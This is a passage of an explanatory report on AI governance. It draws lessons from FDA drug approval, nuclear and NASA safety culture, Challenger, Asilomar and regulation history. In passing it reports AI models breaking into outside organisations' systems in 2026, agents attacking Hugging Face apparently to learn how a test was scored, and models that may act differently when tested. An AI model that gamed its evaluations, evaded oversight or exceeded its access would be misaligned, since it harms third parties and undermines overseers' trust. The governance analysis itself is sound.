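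Slower reviews would also do harm. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, approving it 14 months sooner saves nearly 1,200 people. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, adds that a strict and expensive process also discourages companies from developing new drugs. These losses get less attention than the harm from a drug like Vioxx because nobody can name the patients who would have lived. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews under the fee law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA approved in those years and later withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The second figure leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings, so the net benefit is less certain than it looks. Still, even Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may do more good than harm.

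### What AI has instead

The FDA can refuse to let a drug on the market, but the British and American AI institutes, which test some models before release, cannot block a model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through outside experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are closer to the FDA's, but they resemble its power over drugs already on sale, because a company does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model.

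A company could take on the burden of proof by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators already expect one from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The simplest safety case for an AI model claims that it is unable to do serious harm and offers test results as evidence. That argument fails once the model is capable enough. OpenAI could not use it for GPT-6 Astra and had to base the case for release on safeguards and the model's good behaviour. OpenAI also judged that case itself, whereas a government reviewer like Kelsey can return a drug application as incomplete.

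The 3/*n* rule applies to AI as well. If a model behaves well in all of 3,000 tests, it could still misbehave once in 1,000 uses, or 1,000 times in a million. AI companies can run far more tests than a drug trial can recruit patients, but the rule assumes that each test is independent and resembles real use. Thousands of variations on one scenario add much less information than thousands of different scenarios, and a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Astra had a clean record in OpenAI's test for unauthorised attacks, but how reassuring that is depends on the number and variety of the attempts.

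Independent audits, like those Illinois will require every year from 2028, could check such claims. A yearly audit is closer to an inspection of a company's accounts than to drug approval, because the company may release several models between audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and withdraw their conclusions when the facts behind them change. The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is the best that anyone does today, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models and could benefit from increased demand for audits, but this doesn't weaken their criticism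 of present arrangements, some of which concerns their own work.

Drug companies pay the FDA fees required by law and cannot choose their reviewers, whereas an AI company can hire an auditor it expects to be lenient. An auditor who finds too much may lose the next contract. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, describe the same conflict of interest among organisations that test models. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, a government-backed body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and alternatives to payment by the company under audit. The government institutes and METR do not depend on such payments, but they still need the companies' permission to test an unreleased model.

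The public does not always learn the results, either. Brundage and colleagues note that developers have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of tests that use private information. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to say how far outsiders were involved. Under the EU's code of practice, a company sends its full safety report to the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. The American centre no longer publishes its assessments.

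AI also has no general register in which a company must describe a safety test before running it, so a company can try several versions of a test and report only the one that makes its model look safest. Nobody knows how often this happens. Turner could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a file on every one, but no regulator has such a file on AI models.

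## Safety culture inside organisations

No regulator or auditor can watch everything an AI company does between a model's first training run and its release. For most of that time, safety depends on the company's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that shape how it treats risk when nobody is checking. The term comes from the international inquiry into the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Some evidence links a good safety culture to safer operation, but it is hard to measure and easy to lose. Staff who notice a danger also need the power to act on it, and at AI companies they have often been able to do little more than complain or resign.

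### From Chernobyl to a definition

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of its backup power supply. That August, Soviet officials explained the disaster to experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The agency's safety advisers then wrote a report that introduced the term "safety culture". According to Nuclear Engineering International, the report followed the official Soviet account that only flagrant rule-breaking by the operators could have turned the reactor's weaknesses into a disaster.

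Five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the advisers defined the term as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes nuclear safety "an overriding priority", so that each safety issue gets the attention its significance warrants. Managers contribute by setting clear responsibilities, providing enough staff and training, and rewarding people sensibly. Workers contribute by keeping a questioning attitude, working carefully and being ready to tell others what they find. The advisers expected every organisation to reply "But this is what we do already", so they added a long list of questions to help organisations examine themselves.

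In a 1992 report, the IAEA's advisers revised their view of Chernobyl and found a deficient safety culture among the reactor's designers and regulators as well as its operators. Control rods are supposed to slow a reactor down, but a design fault meant that inserting Chernobyl's rods could briefly speed it up. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered this in 1983, and nobody corrected it. Chernobyl's operators had also never learned the causes of a similar accident near Leningrad in 1975. The advisers still criticised the operators for deliberately changing the test procedure on the spot, which contradicts the claim in *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) that investigators found no departure from procedure.

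### Stopping work, passing on bad news and admitting mistakes

A safety culture depends largely on who may stop work. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, recommended a delay because of the cold. NASA's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, who were free to speak but could not stop the launch. Kroll and colleagues argue that an organisation has to decide beforehand which concerns will be decisive, or it will argue about each one afresh under pressure. OpenAI made such a decision in its rule for pausing work after a serious security alarm, but the rule covers warnings from a monitoring system, not from a worried employee.

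Bad news also has to reach people who can act on it. Kroll and colleagues describe how a test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that rising interest rates could badly damage the bank, and how the department then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss because rates had risen, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, testified that the company ignored its own research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Meta's chief operating officer had also named her conference room "Only Good News", though a room's name proves little.

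People will report their own mistakes only if they expect fair treatment. In its 1991 guidance, the IAEA tells managers to treat errors mainly as experience to learn from. It says they should still discipline people for gross negligence or repeated failings, but not in a way that encourages others to hide mistakes. Confidential reporting by pilots depends on this approach, known as just culture. The psychologist James Reason, whose work influenced the FAA, thought an organisation also needed to encourage reports, learn from them and be flexible enough to change. An organisation that collects reports without learning from them and changing would keep having the same accidents.

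### How exceptions became normal at NASA

Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The gas was not supposed to damage them, but from 1981 engineers sometimes found eroded rings after a flight. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how the engineers came to accept this damage.

After the first damage to a ring, engineers looked for the cause and thought they had found it. The next flight often came back with less damage or none, which seemed to confirm their explanation. Some unusually bad damage occurred in conditions so rare that they did not expect it again. Later, erosion became so frequent that they took it as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted. A second ring had always stopped the gas when the first was damaged. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA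 waived its requirements for the rings instead of halting flights to redesign the joint. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision made sense given the last, and together they moved NASA far from its original standard.

Flights continued without anyone having to break a rule or keep a secret. Everyone responsible knew about the erosion, and NASA reviewed it before each launch. But senior reviewers relied on the analysis of the engineers who had already accepted the risk, and NASA's safety staff could not run their own tests. The agency also needed frequent launches to keep its funding. It stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to study a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle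 at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The essay *Reflections on safety*, by a former spacecraft engineer, gives the final record as two shuttles lost in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5.

The night before the Challenger launch, the engineers lacked the data to persuade NASA that cold was dangerous. They had mostly looked at flights with damaged O-rings, the seals in the booster joints. When the commission investigating the accident included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four launches with O-rings at 63°F or below, compared with 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. Launch morning was far colder than for any previous launch. The O-rings were too stiff to seal one of the joints, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

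NASA then redesigned the boosters, let engineers take part in all its launch reviews and created a new safety office. In 2003 seven more people died when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, because insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had been coming loose for years, and NASA had accepted it much as it had accepted the erosion. Vaughan, who worked on the Columbia investigation, reports that the new office never got direct authority over safety staff across the agency. Many of those staff were still funded by the programmes they were checking. Budget cuts and a run of successful flights then undid other reforms.

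Vaughan warns that hindsight hides the accidents these reforms prevented. It also makes normalisation look easier to recognise than it is. Almost every shuttle flight had faults, and NASA accepted many that never hurt anyone.

### Can good habits prevent accidents in complex systems?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. A university is also complex, but its staff can usually wait a few days to fix a mistake in one department, which reactor operators cannot do. Perrow thought that complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and that no organisation can do both well. Adding safety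 devices may not help, because each one creates new ways for parts of the system to interact. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that had fewer accidents than this theory seemed to allow, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. On a carrier, they found a strict hierarchy for routine work, but even a very junior sailor who saw something wrong could stop a landing. This suggests that an organisation can combine central control with local judgement after all. These "high-reliability organisations" also trained constantly, investigated small irregularities and gave people overlapping duties so they could check one another. But the researchers had chosen them for their good records. Other organisations with the same habits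 may have had disasters, so the research cannot show how much the habits helped.

The American navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. After USS Thresher sank in 1963, it began a programme called SUBSAFE, which certifies that a submarine's hull will keep out water. It has not lost a certified submarine since. USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not fully certified because the navy had cut short its overhaul, but nobody has established why it sank. SUBSAFE's record is impressive, but attitudes may not explain all of it, because the programme also relies on inspections and paperwork, and submarine design improved too.

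The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Since none had ever exploded by accident, he expected the high-reliability researchers to be right. The records contained many more close calls than he had expected. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, which sent pilots to their nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them from taking off.

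A safety device had created the danger, as Perrow's theory would predict. Sagan also found that military organisations explained away close calls to protect their reputations, and so learned little from them. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. However, people did catch the error at Volk Field, and no weapon exploded. La Porte and Rochlin objected that Perrow's theory can hardly be disproved, since every accident supports it and a long period without one only means that the accident has yet to happen. The evidence suggests a position between the two, in which good habits make accidents rarer but do not rule them out. Making accidents rarer is good enough for an airline, but less so for a technology that could cause a catastrophe the first time it fails.

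### Measuring culture

If culture prevents accidents, organisations with better cultures should have better records. An earlier review for the NRC found widespread belief in safety culture but less evidence for it from nuclear plants than from chemical ones. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used 2,876 survey responses collected in 2010 from 63 American nuclear sites, covering matters such as managers' commitment to safety and workers' willingness to raise concerns. It compared each site's average score with its record in 2010 and 2011.

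| Measure of performance | Correlation with culture score, 2010 | Correlation with culture score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety complaints to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Human errors | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Problems with chemical impurities | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

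An asterisk marks a significant correlation, meaning one that would appear by chance less than one time in 20 if there were no real link. A negative figure means that sites with better scores had fewer problems. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which for culture scores and shutdowns was about 14% in 2010 and 7% in 2011. These figures are imprecise because there were only 63 sites, and the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to −0.57. But the link is probably real, because 13 of the 22 correlations the researchers calculated for the overall score were significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

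The correlations do not show that culture made the plants safer. Workers may give a plant a lower score because it keeps breaking down. Old equipment or a shortage of money could also both lower morale and cause shutdowns. The 2011 figures are slightly better evidence because the survey came first, but a badly run plant usually stays badly run for more than a year. Some other measures in the study depended on NRC inspectors' judgement of whether a fault reflected a wider problem with how people worked, which is close to judging culture. The researchers also worked for the NRC and INPO, both of which promote safety culture. Such data cannot be used to predict a meltdown, because none occurred.

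Surveys can also mislead if the people who reply differ from those who don't. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024) examines surveys of the FAA's own aviation safety staff. In 2022 only 30% replied to a long questionnaire about organisational culture in general. The next year the agency asked each person 20 questions about safety, and 37% replied. The NRC's surveys of its staff get response rates of 70% or more. FAA officials concluded from the 2023 survey that their staff felt free to speak up without fear of punishment, but they also found weaknesses in how leaders explained decisions and how the agency shared lessons. Staff who did not feel free to speak up may have been among the 63% who did not reply.

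Even a survey that everyone answered would miss habits that staff take for granted. Before the Columbia accident, most people at NASA would have said sincerely that they put safety first. Vaughan recommends that outsiders spend long enough in an organisation to see what its members no longer notice. NASA instead hired a consulting firm to run a survey, which had a 40% response rate. It had initially given bidders three weeks over Christmas to submit proposals, which Vaughan saw as the same deadline pressure that investigators had just criticised.

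*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) compares a survey result to a person's mood and the culture itself to their personality. European air traffic organisations therefore follow their 48-question survey with confidential workshops, where staff explain the answers. The National Academies also consider scores "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change" and value surveys mainly for starting such conversations.

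### What AI companies inherited

AI companies got many of their habits from universities and technology start-ups, neither of which had much experience of running dangerous machinery. Academic computer scientists traditionally published their work openly and seldom had to consider how it might cause harm. Start-ups prized speed, as in Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things".

David Manheim, a risk researcher, argued in 2023 that AI companies cannot simply copy the routines of safer industries. Pilots practise caution each time they work through a pre-flight checklist, and they would be among the first to die in a crash. The AI risks that most worry Manheim, by contrast, are rare or still in the future, and would mostly harm people outside the company. AI researchers also disagree about what the risks are. He therefore puts more hope in exercises for finding new dangers, such as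 red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. He also favours outside audits, but warns that a company that does not care about safety will treat them as a formality.

The accidents of 2026 weaken part of this argument. Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems during badly configured tests, and a checklist is a good way to catch a wrong setting before a test begins. Checklists would help much less against a model that behaves well only during tests, because nobody yet knows what to put on the list.

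Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as something managers can install. People learn what an organisation values from whom it promotes and what happens to those who delay a release. Appointing an official critic may do little, because in experiments devil's advocates had little effect when colleagues knew the disagreement was only a role. People who actually disagree need access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. The paper is less useful on loss of control over future systems, because Kroll and colleagues reject that concern as speculative and a distraction from present harms.

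### What staff have done

In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and it helped to bring back Sam Altman. This was the most effective staff letter in AI so far, though it was not about safety. The staff clearly had power over the company, but many also owned shares whose value depended on its success.

Individual critics had much less influence. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had sent board members a memo about weak security. He says the company told him the memo was one of the reasons, but OpenAI says his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of the Superalignment team that May, he wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", but his departure also left the company with one fewer internal critic.

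Days later, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he thought this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take the shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises. Anthropic also admitted that some of its departure agreements had restricted criticism, and said it would not enforce them against people with safety concerns.

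In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of them stayed anonymous. They asked companies to support open criticism instead of banning it, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. Their main legal argument was that whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline.

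Legislators have since met some of these demands. Since January 2026, California's law has protected employees of large AI developers who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other staff may have to rely on older laws. The developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report. In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

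The NRC expects American nuclear workers to be able to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, according to its *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*. Workers can also complain directly to the NRC, which shut down the Peach Bottom plant after a tip. Employees of American AI companies have no agency with similar power to complain to.

In July 2026, AI company staff addressed the speed of development in another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work that summer, but both were also dealing with break-ins by their own models, so the pauses are poor evidence that the letter had any effect.

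## Whether standards come only after disasters, and which lessons carry over to AI

In aviation, nuclear power and medicine, disasters have often led to safety rules, but some rules came first. In 1974, biologists gave up promising experiments before those experiments had harmed anyone. These cases matter for AI because many people believe that industries adopt serious safety standards only after a disaster. If that were true, AI safety could achieve little until AI had hurt many people, and the disasters the field fears most would leave nobody to learn from them.

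### Do rules follow disasters?

Most of the safety systems that AI might borrow began after deaths or a bad scare. A poisonous elixir sold in 1937 led to the 1938 drug law, and the crash of TWA Flight 514 led to confidential reporting by pilots. Three Mile Island led to peer inspection of nuclear plants, and the two 737 MAX crashes led to the 2020 law reforming aircraft certification.

Some rules have come before a disaster. Congress set up the liability scheme for nuclear accidents in 1957, 22 years before Three Mile Island, because companies would not build reactors without it. The European Union also passed its AI Act in 2024 without waiting for a catastrophe, and the European Commission can now order a company to withdraw a model. The United States responded to the break-ins of 2026 with an accord that no law enforces. Because those break-ins killed nobody, the response is weak evidence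 of how Congress would react to a real disaster.

The list of accidents that led to rules is also misleading because it starts from rules that became famous. A fair test would start from accidents and near misses and measure how often they led to changes. Often nothing changed. The FAA did not know what to do with United's report of its near miss at Dulles, and other plants received no clear warning after a valve stuck at Davis-Besse in 1977.

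### The pause on recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist, phoned him to object because the virus made hamster cells grow uncontrollably and might cause cancer in people. Berg dismissed the worry at first, but dropped the experiment after talking to colleagues.

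Two years later, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In July 1974 the committee asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The committee could not punish anyone who ignored the request. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone observed the pause anyway, although many scientists disliked it.

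In February 1975 about 150 people, 16 of them journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should happen next (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). They agreed to end the pause and instead recommended precautions, including secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, then made such precautions a condition of its grants.

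Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, studied these events to see what they might teach people worried about AI. Her report suggests several reasons for the scientists' success:

- The field was small, and some of its most respected members led the effort.
- The NIH paid for most of the research, so almost every American biologist had to follow its rules.
- Scientists feared that Congress would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves.
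- On the last evening, a law professor explained what they might owe if their work hurt someone. The talk frightened them, and they produced recommendations the next day.

Nobody enforced the pause itself, so the NIH's money cannot explain it. Social pressure among people who knew one another seems to have been enough to maintain it for a few months.

It also helped that few people yet stood to make money from the technique, but this was changing quickly. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, four months after both men had signed the call for a pause. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In early 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who was trying to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified.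 His colleagues discovered the breach but kept working with the results before eventually destroying the material. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech used artificial genes to avoid the rules, which did not cover them.

Grace found that companies generally followed the guidelines more strictly than universities did, even though the guidelines did not bind companies. Companies had more money to spend on safety and strong reasons to comply. The breach in San Francisco happened at a university, during a race to develop a valuable product. Competition may therefore be a greater danger than private ownership. This offers little reassurance about AI, because its leading developers are private and are racing each other. Berg doubted that another Asilomar would work on issues where economic self-interest was strong.

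### Was Asilomar a success?

The dangers that worried the scientists turned out to be almost nonexistent. Berg writes that researchers have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without documented harm to public health. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can stop before an accident, but not that stopping prevented one. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's findings, credits the conference with safer laboratories in general and says it plausibly averted regulation. Even if it did, that may not have benefited anyone except scientists.

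It is also unclear whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Several participants noticed that scientists thought their own experiments were safe but that other people's might not be. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake. AI companies face the same temptation when they judge their own models.

The scientists paused experiments they could already have done that year, and Grace found no sign that anyone had predicted the technique long before. Work on AI safety began decades before the systems it was most concerned about, so Asilomar is weak evidence about such early work. Grace also judged in 2015 that leading scientists had supported the concerns about DNA research more strongly than AI researchers supported concerns about AI. That difference has shrunk since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed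 the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

Critics object that the organisers kept biological weapons and genetic engineering in humans off the agenda. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out discussion of both when he opened the meeting. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, recounts that one working group wanted the final statement to call for an international ban on altering microbes for military use. The organisers left this out and, after protests, settled for a sentence saying that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to develop weapons with recombinant DNA.

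Berg answers that the other issues were still far off and the meeting had to deal with experiments people were about to do. This is a fair reason for leaving out gene therapy but a poor one for leaving out weapons. Even so, a stronger statement might have changed little. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty, came into force a month after the meeting. The Soviet Union had signed it but continued its weapons programme anyway.

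Other critics object to who was invited. Most of the people judging the risks of the research wanted to continue it. Experts in public health and the environment were largely missing, and so was Science for the People, a group of radical scientists who thought the public should help decide who bore the risks. One of its members thought inviting a single left-wing critic to a meeting of 150 people would have been "a set-up". The organisers also edited the statement after the participants had voted on it.

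The participants also had a narrow idea of safety. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* argues that they equated it with physically containing organisms, which is little help with a crop that farmers are meant to plant outdoors. The same problem arises with AI, because a sealed test environment protects outsiders while a company develops a model, but not after the company sells it to millions of people.

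### Who is ready when a crisis comes

Another view is that a disaster creates an opportunity for new rules, and people who prepared beforehand decide what those rules say. The political scientist John Kingdon called such opportunities "policy windows". In his account, officials notice problems, experts work on solutions and the political mood changes, all largely independently. A new policy becomes possible when the three coincide, which they usually do only briefly.

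The elixir deaths and the thalidomide scare each led the US Congress to pass a drug bill that was already before it but had stalled. The main reform of 1962, a requirement that manufacturers prove their drugs work, had nothing to do with the birth defects thalidomide caused. Bioethicists likewise had answers ready when government commissions sought experts in the 1970s.

Having a plan ready for a crisis is not always enough, because the plan also has to suit those who can block it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several studies of the years after Hiroshima, when governments seriously discussed giving an international body control of uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The United States took a detailed proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it looked like a way to preserve America's lead.

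Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, looked for cases in which scientists or companies had restrained a dangerous technology largely on their own, and found six worth studying. The most successful were Asilomar and an effort by physicists in 1939 and 1940 to keep research on nuclear fission from Germany. Success seemed more likely when the danger was already prominent, the field was small, respected scientists were in favour and the government looked ready to step in. These are one researcher's impressions after a brief look at each case, and these four conditions describe Asilomar so closely that they may just reflect it. Loke advises working out in advance which events could serve as warnings about AI, and being ready to use them.

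Governments often adopt rules written by private groups, as the NIH did after Asilomar, but they don't always improve them. After companies that make DNA to order agreed to screen their customers and orders, the American government issued guidance that Loke describes as weaker than either of the industry's standards.

The break-ins of 2026 were the kind of warning Loke had in mind. METR and Redwood Research already had people who could investigate one of them. The White House Accord included outside audits, which safety researchers had long recommended, but it did not include a threshold at which companies must stop, although METR had proposed one three years earlier. The field had ideas ready, but the companies and the president decided which to accept.

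### What the older systems depended on

Safety systems also rely on features of their industries that people may stop noticing. The table lists seven of these features and shows whether AI has them.

| Condition | Where it helped | Does AI meet it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that people can see and trace to its cause | Aviation | Partly | Hugging Face detected the break-in of July 2026, but OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents |
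| Customers who avoid unsafe products | Aviation | Barely | The 2026 break-ins hit outside organisations, not people who had chosen to use the models |
| A hazard that people can measure | Medicine, nuclear power | Partly | Companies can test hacking skill, but researchers have no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control |
| Products that change slowly | Nuclear power, medicine | No | A company may release several models between yearly audits |
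| Shared liability | Nuclear power | No | Only proposals exist |
| A regulator able to stop operations | All three | Partly in Europe, mostly not in America | The European Commission can have a model withdrawn, but no American agency has a general power to halt training |
| A product that does not adapt to its tests | All three | No | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face apparently to learn how their test was scored |

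Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. Legislators could create shared liability or a regulator that can stop training, much as Congress did for nuclear power. The older industries also lacked some of these conditions at first. Nuclear utilities, for example, founded INPO when they still owed little for one another's accidents.

Pressure from customers might also grow. In Loke's account of the DNA companies, large drug manufacturers pushed their suppliers to screen orders to protect their own reputations. Banks and hospitals that buy AI could make similar demands, though they would have less reason to care about dangers to strangers.

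Speed is harder to fix, because a model can become more capable after its training ends, whereas a drug's molecules stay the same after the FDA approves it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that developers can let a finished model compute for longer, have it try a problem many times or connect it to new tools. The EU's rules presume that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ calculations to train might need only 10²⁴ if the model did more computation each time someone used it. The model would then have the same ability but fall below the EU's threshold.

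Regulators would therefore have to watch models in use. Ansari rates 20 ways of doing this, such as monitoring requests or cutting off a dangerous user, and finds that 15 rely on technology that large providers already sell or use. None would be adequate against a powerful government that runs the model itself.

The older industries offer the least help with the last condition. An aeroplane flies the same whether or not an inspector is watching. Companies do sometimes cheat on tests, and Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run more cleanly when they detected an official emissions test. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Monitoring AI models during real work could reveal similar differences, but a model, unlike Volkswagen's cars, might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

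### The argument over analogies

Scholars disagree about how much these differences matter. Hatz reviews 43 works that look to nuclear technology for lessons about AI. Those on safety rules within a single country are fairly optimistic, and recommend that developers prove their systems keep risks below a preset limit, that one public body oversee them, and that companies decide beforehand which incidents to report. Proposals for an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites meet much more scepticism, because inspectors can count uranium more easily than they can find copies of a program.

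Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicine and aviation. In those four industries, governments usually decide how much risk is acceptable, companies must show that they stay within that limit, and inspectors keep checking. AI companies mostly set their own limits, which tend to be vague. This is still largely true in the United States, but less so in Europe. The comparison does not show that governments could set a sensible limit for AI now. Regulators can specify how often a reactor core may melt because engineers can estimate the chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for a model escaping its developer's control.

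Critics think such comparisons mislead because AI is software with thousands of uses, it spreads easily, private companies control it, and experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when two technologies differ greatly. It can supply concepts, warn against plans that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, one study in the review notes that Soviet spies got through the wartime secrecy around the atomic bomb. It concludes that AI developers should not count on secrecy to keep their lead while they leave safety work until the last moment.

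This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that a rule that worked for reactors would work for AI. The optimism of the 43 works is also weak evidence, because Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations, and a scholar who thought the comparison worthless would have had little reason to write such a work.

### The cost of too much caution

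Some critics accept the comparison with nuclear power but draw the opposite lesson. After inflation, American reactors completed in the late 1980s cost several times as much per unit of capacity as those completed around 1970. The critics blame regulators for changing the rules during construction, which forced builders to redo finished work. They also blame the principle that operators should keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", which sets no point at which a plant is safe enough. Utilities cancelled many reactors and burned more coal. Pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting Chernobyl, so the critics argue that rules meant to save lives led to many deaths.

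Regulation was one of several causes. Interest rates rose, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and American companies kept building reactors to different designs. South Korea also regulates its reactors but has built them much more cheaply, partly by repeating the same designs. Still, the critics are right that it is easy to overlook the harm from a power plant that was never built or a drug that was delayed. Strict rules for AI could delay medical discoveries. They could also protect the largest companies from competition, because those companies can best afford to comply.

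The nuclear example also gives AI companies a reason to be careful. Some of the expensive rules came after Three Mile Island, when the public had lost confidence in the industry. A company that wants light regulation should therefore want to prevent the first serious accident, even at a competitor.

Asilomar suggests that starting with strict rules and loosening them later can limit the harm of being wrong. The pause lasted about seven months, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978, once researchers knew more. By 2015 the guidelines placed few limits on recombinant DNA research. This approach delayed biology somewhat but did not stop it. It would be riskier for AI. Each safe experiment with recombinant DNA was some evidence that the next would be safe, but a new AI model may be able to do things its predecessors could not, so their good record is weaker evidence that the new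 model is safe.
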